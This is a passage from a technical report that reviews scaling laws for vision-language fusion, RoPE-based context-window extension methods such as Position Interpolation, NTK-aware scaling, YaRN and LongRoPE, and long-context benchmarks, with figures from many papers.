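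Chou and colleagues removed repetition loops and malformed answers from the outputs before analyzing them. That makes sense for studying how a model reasons when it works properly, but a release test should count these as failures because users will get them too.

### Experiments that vary the timing

While designing Kimi K2.5, Moonshot tested whether it matters when images are added to training. It kept the total numbers of text and image tokens fixed and changed only the timing. In the early run, images made up 10% of the data throughout. The late run had no images until the last fifth of training, when they made up 50% of the data. According to *Kimi K2.5*, the early run did better on visual knowledge (25.8 against 24.2), visual reasoning (43.8 against 39.0) and reading text in images (65.7 against 61.5), and slightly better on all three text measures. Its largest advantage was 4.8 points,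 far too small to account for a gap of 30 points.

*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier and much larger study with a similar name but a different question. It compares "late fusion", in which a model has a separate vision encoder, with "early fusion", in which image patches go almost directly into the language model. The study covers 457 models, nearly all of them trained on images and text from scratch. With the same computing budget, the two designs reached almost the same loss. For both, the loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.049. Early fusion was more efficient to train and needed fewer parameters. After instruction training at 1.5 billion parameters, the early-fusion model averaged 47.6 on a set of image questions, against 46.8 for the late-fusion model.

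In one part of their study, Shukor and colleagues compared training from scratch with training that began from a one-billion-parameter model already trained on more than 2 trillion text tokens. On captions, the model trained from scratch caught up in fewer than 100 billion tokens. On text and on documents that mix text with pictures, it could need up to a trillion. The head start from text training therefore lasts much longer for language than for describing pictures. This favours mixing in images from the start for a developer who has to pay for the text training anyway, whereas someone who downloads a released model gets the benefit of that training without paying for it.

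### A formula for the trade-off

Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, trained models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters and fitted a formula that covers both early and late fusion. It predicts the loss, separately for text and for image captions:

L = L₀ + A · D^(−α) ± B · ρ(R) · Φ

L₀ is a constant. The second term describes ordinary learning. Loss falls as the effective amount of data D grows, and A and α set the size and speed of the fall. D gives less weight to the other kind of data. For caption loss, a text token counts as only 0.013 of a caption token, so text training hardly helps a model predict captions. For text loss, a caption token counts as 0.438 of a text token.

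The last term is a shift that begins when images enter the training data. It raises text loss (plus sign) and lowers caption loss (minus sign). B is the shift's maximum size, and R is the share of captions in the data from that point on. The function ρ(R) = kR / (kR + 1 − R) rises from 0 to 1 as R grows, where k measures how strongly captions influence the model relative to text. Φ starts at 0 and approaches 1 as training on the mixture continues.

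If the total amounts of text and captions are fixed, D doesn't depend on when the images are introduced, but the shift does. Late fusion packs the captions into a shorter period, which raises R and makes the shift larger, so the model gets worse at predicting text and better at predicting captions. Liew and colleagues tested this at two model sizes with a fixed budget of 56 billion tokens.

| When captions enter | Caption share from then on | Caption loss, 300M / 1B | Text loss, 300M / 1B |
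|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 45% | 1.15 / 0.97 | 3.41 / 3.03 |
| Late, with text still in the mix | 78% | 1.05 / 0.90 | 3.53 / 3.16 |
| After all the text | 100% | 0.99 / 0.87 | 6.31 / 5.85 |

For the smaller model, the fitted values predict that moving from a 45% share to a 78% share will raise text loss by 0.13, close to the measured rise of 0.12. With captions alone, text ability collapses. Liew and colleagues left that case out when fitting the text formula, so the enormous penalty in the bottom row shouldn't be taken as typical of late fusion. Keeping some text in the mixture avoids most of that penalty.

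To cover different model sizes, the formula multiplies B by N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters, and adds a term for the general benefit of size. For text, γ is almost zero, so the penalty barely changes as models grow. For captions, γ is 0.5, so a model four times as large gets half the advantage from late fusion. From the smaller to the larger model in the table, the latest schedule's caption advantage over the earliest shrank by 40%, somewhat less than the formula predicts.

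Liew and colleagues conclude that early fusion is the better choice overall, partly because late fusion's lower caption loss didn't lead to better results on visual benchmarks. The benchmark results are weaker support for that conclusion. Scores on two of the three benchmarks barely changed between schedules, so those benchmarks may be too coarse to show a difference in models this small. On the third, DocVQA, which tests reading documents, the larger model's error measure improved from 3.10 with early fusion to 2.67 with the 78% mixture.

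Early fusion also slows a model's learning of text. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a native model needs 4.7% more compute than a text-only model to reach the same text loss when there is one image-data token for every ten text tokens, and 16.9% more when there are three. However, the native models got better at spatial reasoning, even in questions without images. Moonshot reports that Kimi K2.5 also improved on text after reinforcement learning on visual tasks, with its score on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro rising from 84.7% to 86.4%. Without a matching run on text tasks, it's hard to know how much of that rise came from the images.

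### How far this applies to a frozen backbone

In all these experiments, training could change the language model's weights, whereas a projector-only retrofit keeps them frozen. The text penalty that Liew and colleagues measured arises because captions and text compete for the same weights. A frozen retrofit avoids this penalty on prompts without images, which is an advantage over both early and late fusion.

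The caption advantage doesn't carry over either, since it comes from the whole model adapting to training data rich in captions. The formula has no term for the number of trainable weights, and a projector makes up well under 0.01% of GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 also has over 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. At that size, the formula gives a late-fusion advantage about 7% as large as at 3.5 billion parameters, but this extrapolates too far beyond the models studied to be reliable.

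A frozen retrofit lacks the joint training that Moonshot gave Kimi K2.5. Moonshot first trained the vision encoder on about a trillion tokens with a smaller language model. Then, in what *Kimi K2.5* describes as a very short stage, it updated only the projector to connect the encoder to the trillion-parameter backbone. Baseten's supervised training was much like this second stage, but with the encoder of the next Kimi model. Moonshot went on to train the full model on 15 trillion tokens, whereas Baseten's 66,000 images amount to at most 270 million image tokens per pass.

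Joint training may also specialize parts of the language model for images, which a projector can't do. When Shukor and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models on images and text together, some experts came to handle mostly images and others mostly text, especially in the first and last layers. A backbone trained only on text won't have developed image experts. The frozen retrofits work without them, but perhaps less accurately.

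The 29-point difference between the two gpt-oss retrofits could be due to the frozen weights, the much smaller amount of training, or both. The test that would settle the routing question, comparing a projector alone with a projector plus LoRA, would also help separate these causes if it included a third version with all the weights trained. Each version would be tested on MMMU-Pro and on reading small text, with and without the images. If the smaller amount of training explains most of the difference, frozen retrofits could improve a great deal with more training and no change to the backbone.

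## Extending the context window

People can lengthen the context window of most open-weight models without adding new networks. They change a few numbers that control how the model encodes position, then usually train the model briefly on long documents. The main methods date from 2023, and developers still use the best known, YaRN, in models released in late 2026.

### Rotary position embedding

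Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced RoPE. It splits a query or key of d numbers into d/2 pairs and treats each pair as a point on a plane. At position m, the software rotates pair i by the angle m·θᵢ, where

θᵢ = b^(−2i/d), for i = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1

The constant b is the base, originally 10,000. Pair 0 turns by one radian per token regardless of the base, and each later pair turns more slowly.

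For a query at position m and a key at position n, this gives

score = Σᵢ [Aᵢ cos((m − n)θᵢ) + Bᵢ sin((m − n)θᵢ)]

Aᵢ and Bᵢ come from the contents of the query and key.

In Llama 2, for example, which Meta released in 2023, each attention head (a separate copy of the attention calculation within a layer) uses vectors of 128 numbers, which form 64 pairs. The base is 10,000 and the window is 4,096 tokens. The fastest pair completes a turn every 6.3 tokens, or 652 turns over the window. The slowest would need about 54,400 tokens for one turn, so it rotates only 27 degrees within the window.

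### Why models fail beyond the trained length

Training shapes the queries and keys so that the terms of this sum add up to sensible scores at the distances that occur in training. At longer distances, the fast pairs repeat angles they have already passed through many times, but the slow pairs reach new ones. At a distance of 65,536 tokens, Llama 2's slowest pair would turn 434 degrees.

In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) fitted the formula for attention scores to random points at distances of up to 2,048 tokens. The fitted scores stayed roughly between −1 and 1 in that range but could exceed 8,000 outside it. Attention converts scores into proportions exponentially, so a token with a score that large would receive nearly all the attention.

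Real models fail in the way this predicts. The original LLaMA had a window of 2,048 tokens. On books, its 7-billion-parameter version had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 7.20 at that length and over 1,000 at twice the length. Chen and colleagues point out that past its window, such a model can't use even nearby text. For example, it can't answer a question at position 3,000 even if the evidence is at position 2,900.

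Training on longer text without changing RoPE extends the context window very little. After more than 10,000 steps on sequences of 8,192 tokens, the usable window grew only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

### Position Interpolation

Chen and colleagues' solution was to squeeze the new positions into the old range. If L is the original window, L′ the new one and s = L′/L, then Position Interpolation (PI) rotates pair i by

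(m/s)·θᵢ

With s = 16, position 65,536 gets the angles that position 4,096 had before. A hobbyist known as kaiokendev found the same method independently. Chen and colleagues proved a bound on the error in a score between two trained positions that is about 600 times smaller than the corresponding bound for scores beyond the trained range.

The model still needs some training, because neighbouring tokens are now only 1/s as far apart in angle. When the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's window was extended to 8,192 tokens, its perplexity at full length was 16.10 before training, 7.12 after 200 steps and 6.95 after 1,000. The researchers also tested whether models could retrieve a five-digit passkey hidden in irrelevant text. They used a lenient standard, counting a distance as usable if the model succeeded in 20% of trials. By this test, models extended to up to 32,768 tokens could use the whole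 window after 200 steps.

The longest extension took 1,000 steps with 128 sequences of 32,768 tokens each, or about 4.2 billion tokens. This is within the range of 1 to 10 billion tokens that the research group EleutherAI says PI usually requires. The training ran on 128 A100 processors, mainly for their memory.

PI's weakness is that it slows every pair equally. Llama 2's fastest pair normally turns 57 degrees from one token to the next, but only 3.6 degrees when s = 16, which makes word order harder to detect. Chen and colleagues suspected this when scores fell on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The score was 76.1% for the original model, 73.2% with an 8,192-token window, and 64.7% with a 32,768-token window.

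### The NTK-aware change of base

Another hobbyist, bloc97, posted an alternative called "NTK-aware" scaling on Reddit in 2023. It leaves the fastest pair unchanged, slows the slowest by the full factor s, and slows the pairs in between by intermediate amounts. The name refers to neural tangent kernel theory, which suggests that networks learn fine distinctions poorly if their input lacks high-frequency components.

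Changing the base is enough to do all this. The fastest pair has i = 0, so the base doesn't affect it. For the slowest pair, i = d/2 − 1, and the new base b′ has to satisfy

b′^(−(d−2)/d) = b^(−(d−2)/d) / s

which gives

b′ = b · s^(d/(d−2))

For Llama 2 with s = 16, the base rises from 10,000 to about 167,000.

Without any training, changing the base worked better than PI over part of the new window. In *YaRN*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) tested both methods on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with s = 4, which should extend the window to 8,192 tokens. On mathematical text of 4,096 tokens, perplexity was 3.84 with the changed base and 6.39 with PI. At 8,192 tokens, it was above 10 with the changed base and 6.18 with PI.

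The change of base breaks down early because some slow pairs still turn further than they did in training. In Llama 2, pair 46 makes 0.87 of a turn during training. With s = 16, the new base slows it by a factor of only 7.6, so it makes 1.84 turns by 65,536 tokens. Users therefore have to set s higher than the extension they want and find the right value by trial and error.

Developers who can do more training have still changed the base. Meta raised it to 1,000,000 for its programming model Code Llama. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes raising the base from 50,000 to 1,000,000 when lengthening InternLM2's window from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens.

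### YaRN

YaRN decides how much to slow each pair from the number of turns it makes in the original window:

rᵢ = L·θᵢ / 2π

A pair that turns many times carries information about relative distance between nearby tokens, so YaRN leaves it alone. A pair that never completes a turn has a different angle at every position, and larger angles would be new to the model, so YaRN slows it by the full factor s. It blends the two treatments for the pairs between:

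θᵢ′ = (1 − γᵢ)·θᵢ/s + γᵢ·θᵢ

Here γᵢ is 0 if rᵢ is below 1, 1 if rᵢ is above 32, and (rᵢ − 1)/31 otherwise. Peng and colleagues chose the thresholds 1 and 32 by experiment on Llama models. For Llama 2 with s = 16, they give the following result.

| Pairs | Number of pairs | Turns in 4,096 tokens | Change in rotation speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 21 | 652 down to 37 | None |
| 21 to 45 | 25 | 31.7 down to 1.004 | Blended |
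| 46 to 63 | 18 | 0.87 down to 0.08 | Divided by 16 |

Pair 30, for example, makes 8.7 turns. Its γ is 0.25, so its new speed is 0.75/16 + 0.25 ≈ 0.30 times the old one.

This uneven rescaling is known as NTK-by-parts. YaRN adds an attention temperature t, which divides every score before the model converts the scores into proportions. Peng and colleagues recommend setting t so that

√(1/t) = 0.1 ln(s) + 1

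This attention factor is 1.277 for s = 16 and 1.347 for s = 32. The software multiplies both queries and keys by it, so the scores grow by its square, 1.63 and 1.81. Larger scores concentrate attention on fewer tokens, which plausibly offsets the tendency of a longer text to spread attention over more of them. The formula was fitted to perplexity measurements on LLaMA models, and its constants have no theoretical basis. EleutherAI found that a constant of 0.07 worked better than 0.1 for Mistral 7B, and recommends trying several values on any new model.

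Peng and colleagues compared all four methods on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with its context window extended from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens. MMLU is a test of general knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Method | Perplexity at 32,768 tokens, no training | The same after 400 steps | MMLU after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | | 35.7 |
| Position Interpolation | Over 100 | 3.57 | 25.9 |
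| NTK-aware | Over 10 | 8.49 | 27.7 |
| NTK-by-parts | Over 10 | 2.81 | 32.7 |
| YaRN | 3.45 | 2.77 | 30.0 |

YaRN beat PI throughout, but most of its advantage after training came from the uneven rescaling. The temperature made a large difference without training but only a small one with it. YaRN without the temperature kept more of the original MMLU score.

For Llama 2, Peng and colleagues trained with s = 16 for 400 steps on batches of 64 book segments, each 65,536 tokens long, or 1.7 billion tokens in total. They then set s to 32 and trained for 200 more steps on segments of the same length. The 7-billion-parameter model retrieved passkeys with 99.4% accuracy in prompts of up to 131,072 tokens, twice as long as anything in its training. The extension took 384 A100-hours, or two days on a machine with eight processors. An evaluator should therefore assume that outsiders can afford to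 multiply the window of a small model. For large models, training can still take a lot of compute. *MrRoPE* (2026) cites 57,740 processor-hours for extending the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 32,768 tokens with an earlier method that required more training.

### Rescaling with and without training

A model can have low perplexity while ignoring most of its input, because nearby text is often enough to predict the next word. YaRN's perplexity of 3.45 is therefore weak evidence that the training can be skipped. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) compared YaRN, without further training, with cutting the input to the model's original context length. On texts up to twice that length, both kept perplexity low, but neither could retrieve information far from the question. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) describes the same combination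 of low perplexity and poor retrieval in models whose RoPE base is unsuitable, and derives a minimum base for each intended length.

Even perplexity can depend on the kind of text. In *LongRoPE*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) doubled Llama 2's window using YaRN without further training. Perplexity at 8,192 tokens was 3.49 on mathematical documents but 32.64 on books, where position interpolation (PI) gave 10.65.

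Training makes YaRN much more effective on long inputs. In one comparison in *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), a model using YaRN without training averaged 24.4 on inputs longer than the training length. Training with YaRN raised the average to 59.3, and training with a randomised version raised it to 72.7.

Papers disagree about how far the context window can be extended without training. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) puts the general limit at four times the training length. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* argues that every such method must fail because it has to compress the slow rotations, and proposes removing the position encoding instead. *MrRoPE* is evidence against the claim that failure is inevitable. Its training-free method distributes the rescaling differently. On RULER,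 a set of synthetic long-text tests, the method's accuracy stayed stable up to 128,000 tokens, whereas YaRN's dropped sharply beyond 64,000.

For now, it is safest to assume that extending the context window without further training only raises the input limit. For example, if someone doubles gpt-oss-120b's scaling factor, the model will probably still write fluently but may fail to use much of a longer input.

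### Long documents and training in stages

The training data can be ordinary. Chen and colleagues got similar benchmark results from two general text collections, presumably because the model was adjusting to new positions rather than learning new facts. The dataset can also be small. *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024) describes extending a chat version of Llama 2 to 16,384 tokens with about 100 conversations, each at least 10,000 tokens long.

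The length of the training documents matters more. In *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) linked high uncertainty in attention to retrieval errors. They found that training on longer sequences reduced this uncertainty and improved results on inputs longer than those used in training. However, few documents run to a million tokens, and training on them takes a lot of memory.

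LongRoPE avoids this by extending the window in stages. It replaces YaRN's fixed rule with a search for the best slowdown for each pair and the best number of opening tokens to leave unscaled. The search starts with the settings from PI, NTK-aware scaling and YaRN, and random variations of them. In each of up to 40 rounds, it measures the candidates' perplexity on a few long books, keeps the best, and mutates and combines those to make new candidates. To save time, it considers only settings in which slower pairs get at least as much rescaling as faster ones.

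Ding and colleagues applied it to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as follows:

1. They searched for settings for windows of 128,000 and 256,000 tokens.
2. They trained the model for 400 steps at the shorter length on eight A100s.
3. They switched to the settings for the longer window and trained for another 600 steps on 16 A100s.
4. They searched again, this time for a window of about two million tokens, and did no further training.

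With batches of 32, the two training stages processed about 6.7 billion tokens. The final model found a passkey at least 90% of the time at every length up to two million tokens, though there were only ten trials per length. Perplexity on books was 6.17 at 256,000 tokens and 7.08 at two million. When Ding and colleagues used YaRN for the last step instead, perplexity at two million tokens was 8.27.

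The same procedure worked less well on Mistral 7B, whose passkey accuracy fell to 60% at the full length. The researchers attribute the weaker result to training that model on sequences of only 16,384 tokens. Training on sequences shorter than the target context evidently has limits, although it worked for YaRN when the target was twice the training length.

### Losses on short text

Extending the context window usually makes a model slightly worse at ordinary prompts, because the original positions now occupy a narrower range of angles. The size of the loss is hard to establish. Peng and colleagues report that the MMLU score fell from 43.8% to 41.7% when they extended the window of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 131,072 tokens. Ding and colleagues measured 41.8% for the extended model but 46.6% for the original. The loss is therefore 2.1 or 4.8 points, depending on which baseline is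 correct.

Developers can limit the damage by keeping short text in the training data. Half of the data in InternLM2's long-context stage was still shorter than 4,096 tokens. Ding and colleagues instead searched for separate settings for prompts under about 8,000 tokens, and had the software switch to them automatically. This raised the average benchmark score of their two-million-token Llama 2 from 47.9 to 50.8. The new settings could not undo the changes to the weights, and MMLU remained at 39.6%.

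Extending the window can worsen performance on short text, so earlier test results may also no longer apply. With a fixed factor, YaRN alters 43 of Llama 2's 64 rotary dimension pairs on every prompt, including those that would have fit in the original window. The model's refusals and answers to short questions may therefore change even if its weights stay the same. By contrast, adding an image connector to a frozen model doesn't change how it processes text-only prompts.

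Dynamic scaling avoids the problem by setting s to the larger of 1 and the current length divided by L, so the model runs exactly as before until the text outgrows the original window. Beyond that point, each new token changes the angles of all the earlier ones. Many programs store keys after rotating them, but Peng and colleagues warn that they need to store them unrotated for dynamic scaling to work correctly. An evaluator therefore needs to know both the length the scaling allows and whether it is fixed or dynamic.

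### Memory for keys and values

While generating text, a model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it needn't compute them again. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with 32 layers and two bytes per number, each token takes up

32 layers × 2 vectors × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes = 524,288 bytes

The key-value cache takes 2 gibibytes for the original window and 64 for 131,072 tokens, about five times as much as the weights. None of the rescaling methods changes this figure, so a developer can extend the model with little compute and then find that few users have the hardware to fill the new window.

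Newer architectures have largely removed this obstacle. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model that DeepSeek released in September 2026, reports that the part of the store that grows with the text takes up 890 bytes per token, so a million-token prompt needs under a gigabyte. DeepSeek achieved this by sharing keys and values between layers and storing them at four-bit precision. Computation per generated token also rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 to a million tokens. These savings depend on the architecture and on how DeepSeek trained it, so outsiders can't easily add them to an older model, but they do benefit when they extend a model that already has them.

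### YaRN in 2026 and its successors

YaRN is still in use, including in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. According to vLLM's guide to running the model, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, it reaches its window of 1,048,576 tokens by applying YaRN with a factor of 16 to a training window of 65,536. DeepSeek extended the window itself, 34 trillion tokens into a 45-trillion-token training run, so the model's performance is weak evidence of what could be achieved by extending a finished model with little compute. Outside researchers use YaRN too. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) used it to extend Llama 2 because it needs little computing power.

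In models like gpt-oss, some layers attend only to a short window of recent tokens. The distances between tokens in those layers stay short, so only the full-attention layers need rescaling. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes extending the language model Mellum 2 from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens by applying YaRN only in its full-attention layers. This did better on RULER than raising the base in every layer, and far better than leaving the base unchanged, which collapsed beyond 32,000 tokens. The developers did not test YaRN in every layer, so some of the gain over raising the base may come from YaRN itself rather than from restricting it to certain layers.

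Other work tries to make models less sensitive to exact positions. *Shuffle the Context* (2026) reports that an ordinary fine-tuned Llama model, stretched past its fine-tuning length with YaRN, scored 42.03 at 128,000 tokens but only 23.90 at 256,000. Its training method disturbs the position numbers and rewards the model for keeping its outputs consistent, which improved results at both lengths. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* tests RoPE-ID, a variant of RoPE, on models with one billion parameters. After training at 128,000 tokens, RoPE-ID did better than YaRN on longer inputs and worse on shorter ones, and a combination of the two beat both at every length.

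*AdaRoPE* (2026) may offer the most useful of these methods for people modifying a released model. It learns separate rotation speeds and temperatures for different attention heads, whereas YaRN applies the same ones to all heads. This can take as few as 100 training samples, and the rest of the model stays frozen. AdaRoPE clearly outperformed YaRN on long-text tasks in tests that extended SmolLM-2-1.7B and Llama-3-8B from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. If it works as well on much larger models, an outsider could distribute a long-context extension as a small file of position settings for use with the developer's original weights.

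## Checking and using a longer context window

A model's effective context length is the longest input at which it still meets a chosen standard on a chosen task. This length is often much shorter than the model's context window, so anyone evaluating a model with an extended window has to measure it.

### Perplexity and planted sentences

Low perplexity doesn't show that a model uses distant text, as the results for YaRN without training showed. In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024), even the original Llama 2, with its 4,096-token window, had perplexity comparable to that of models with longer windows. Perplexity still has some use, since *Giraffe* (2023) reports that it rises sharply once a text is too long for a model to handle at all, but is less sensitive to the decline in performance that begins at shorter lengths. *How Data Shapes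 RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) describes a similar problem with arithmetic. Position Interpolation (PI) cut Llama 2's perplexity at 8,192 tokens from over 100 to 4.39, but this drop overstated how well the model could do the arithmetic.

A variant called LongPPL counts only the tokens that depend on distant text. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, had a reference model predict each token twice, once from the full text and once from a chunk of about 4,000 tokens. They kept a token if

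ℓ(full) < 2 and ℓ(chunk) − ℓ(full) > 2

where ℓ is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reference model gives the token. The first condition requires a probability above 13.5% with the full text. The second requires the full text to make the token at least 7.4 times as probable as the chunk does. LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on these tokens alone. This is a better measure, but it still concerns predicting text and not completing a task.

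The usual alternative is the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which an evaluator plants a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asks the model for it. The passkey tests used on PI and YaRN are examples. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) criticises the method because the evidence is so short, the planted sentence is unrelated to the surrounding text and so easier to find, and the task is artificial. A model can pass by matching words in the question to words in the planted sentence, which is a small part of what people want from a long window.

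### RULER, NoLiMa and later tests

RULER, from 2024, has 13 tasks that an evaluator can generate at any length. Some involve several items planted in the text. Others require the model to follow a chain of references, find the most frequent words or answer questions using text that includes distracting paragraphs.

NoLiMa (2025) removes the matching words between the question and the relevant text. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, and making this connection gets much harder as the text grows. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that the scores of two small open models fell between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, from 36.7% to 17.2%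 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 30.6% to 4.0% for Qwen3-4B. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NoLiMa to a million characters and requires the model to cite the sentence that supports its answer, which helps expose lucky guesses.

Two other common tests are MRCR, in which the model must reproduce a particular reply from a long conversation full of similar ones, and GraphWalks, in which it traces routes through a long list of connections. *LEAPS* (2026) found that commercial models scored close to the maximum on simple recall at 512,000 tokens. It argues that MRCR and GraphWalks also test only recall, even though scores on them vary more.

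A model's effective context length depends on the task, because longer text adds more work to some tasks than to others. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) points out that finding one phrase requires the same amount of information however long the text is, while a task that uses nearly every entry in a list requires more work with each entry added.

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) varied a task's difficulty while keeping its length at about 128,000 tokens. Models searched a list of random words for five in a row that met a condition. When each word had to contain certain letters, the open models GLM 5.1, MiniMax 2.7 and Qwen 3.5 succeeded in 76%, 50% and 45% of trials. When the five words had to be in alphabetical order, they succeeded in 8%, 8% and 0%. With eight near-miss sequences added around the list, all three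 models scored zero.

The near-misses also lowered the score of the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, from 97% to 1%. It scored 98% when Jain and Velingker placed the near-misses close to the right answer. The model could evidently tell a correct sequence from a nearly correct one, but not when it had to search the whole list for them.

However, these scores also depend on the 16,000-token output limit, which was the main cause of failure. Raising the limit to 128,000 tokens increased GPT-5.4's score on the alphabetical task from 62% to 92%. The open models might also improve with more tokens for reasoning, so their results are weak evidence of a fixed limit on what they can do.

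### Scores at a million tokens

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) includes two tests at a million tokens, MRCR and CorpusQA. DeepSeek considers CorpusQA closer to real use. Successors to the closed models in the comparison have since come out.

| Model and reasoning setting | MRCR | CorpusQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, maximum | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, none | 44.7 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, maximum | 78.7 | 60.5 |
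| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, none | 37.5 | 15.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 76.3 | 53.8 |

So the best open model scored between two leading closed ones. Its retrieval was stable up to 128,000 tokens and then declined. Switching off reasoning cut DeepSeek-V4-Pro's MRCR score nearly in half, with the same weights and context window. That drop was larger than the gap between any two models in the table at their higher settings.

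### Several extension methods on one model

Studies of extension methods often use different models and data, so their results are hard to compare. *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applied the main methods to the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, extending its window from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. The methods that involve training used the same billion tokens of text and largely the same training settings. The study ran each RULER task 500 times at every length.

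Dynamic NTK combines the NTK-aware change of base with dynamic scaling. The comparison also includes CLEX, which learns how to rescale the rotation speeds, and two other methods, Self-Extend and LongLoRA. Self-Extend needs no training; it keeps exact positions for nearby tokens and groups distant ones so that no distance exceeds those seen in training. LongLoRA saves computation by restricting attention to blocks during training, and updates the model through LoRA.

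| Method | Perplexity at 32K | RULER at 4K | RULER at 32K | RULER at 64K | Many-example task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, unchanged | | 80.9 | | | |
| Dynamic NTK, no training | 14.52 | 81.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 64.5 |
| Self-Extend, no training | 6.11 | 65.0 | 29.5 | 9.3 | 72.0 |
| PI | 5.85 | 84.6 | 57.7 | 0.0 | 75.5 |
| YaRN | 5.85 | 79.1 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| CLEX | 5.82 | 50.2 | 52.2 | 30.6 | 74.0 |
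| Dynamic NTK, trained at 32K | 5.79 | 86.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 | 71.0 |
| Dynamic NTK, trained at 64K | 5.93 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 49.3 | 73.0 |
| LongLoRA | 9.89 | 10.6 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 55.5 |

PI and YaRN have nearly the same perplexity (5.95 and 5.93), but PI scores over 20 points higher on RULER at 32,768 tokens. YaRN could also find a planted sentence throughout the trained window, so an evaluator who relied on perplexity and this needle test would have missed its weakness.

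Lu and colleagues nevertheless defend perplexity, reporting that it generally tracks performance for methods that keep full attention. They suspect that earlier studies disagreed because they lacked controls. Their own figures support using perplexity to reject a broken extension, but not to choose between working ones, where the differences are small. Untrained dynamic NTK fails and has clearly worse perplexity, but the five trained methods with full attention range only from 5.79 to 5.93, and the one with the worst perplexity has the best RULER score.

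The table's ranking of methods is less certain than it looks. Lu and colleagues searched for good scaling factors for dynamic NTK but used the original ones for PI and YaRN, which may explain part of dynamic NTK's lead. YaRN's low score also contrasts with the results Peng and colleagues published for it, so the low score may be due to this particular recipe.

Training made the model worse on short inputs. On a code-completion test with prompts averaging about 1,000 tokens, the original model scored 68.2 and the trained versions scored between 49.5 and 57.1. Self-Extend, which leaves the weights unchanged, scored 68.5, so the training text may have caused much of this loss. But Self-Extend also leaves nearby positions unchanged, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training text from the effect of changing those positions.

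The newer *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* compares methods that change how a model handles positions without training it. On NoLiMa at 32,000 tokens, Self-Extend raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 17.2% to 22.8%, STRING raised it to 26.7%, and the paper's own method raised it to 29.1%. The paper's method also raised the score at 4,000 tokens from 36.7% to 56.5%. A developer's settings therefore may not get the best performance from a model's weights, even within the original context window.

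### Extended windows and developer-trained ones

Most developers also start with a short window and lengthen it. DeepSeek began training V4 on sequences of 4,000 tokens, then increased the length to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained that model on 34 billion tokens at the million-token length near the end of pretraining. An outsider's extension usually differs mainly in how much long text is used and at what stage of training.

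One way to compare context windows is by the longest tested input at which a model keeps at least 85% of its score on the shortest. The table applies this measure to the scores already given, to NVIDIA's scores for Nemotron 3 Super, and to a version of Nemotron-3-Nano from *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026), which describes further training of that model for Indian languages.

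| Model | Test | Shortest input | Longest input | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, YaRN to 32K | RULER | 79.1 at 4K | 37.0 at 32K | 4K |
| Llama 2 7B, dynamic NTK to 32K | RULER | 86.6 at 4K | 59.4 at 32K | 8K |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, further trained | RULER recall | 96.6 at 8K | 46.9 at 128K | 32K |
| Nemotron 3 Super, base model | RULER | 92.3 at 64K | 71.0 at 1M | 512K |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NoLiMa | 36.7 at 4K | 17.2 at 32K | 8K |
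| Qwen3-4B | NoLiMa | 30.6 at 4K | 4.0 at 32K | 4K |

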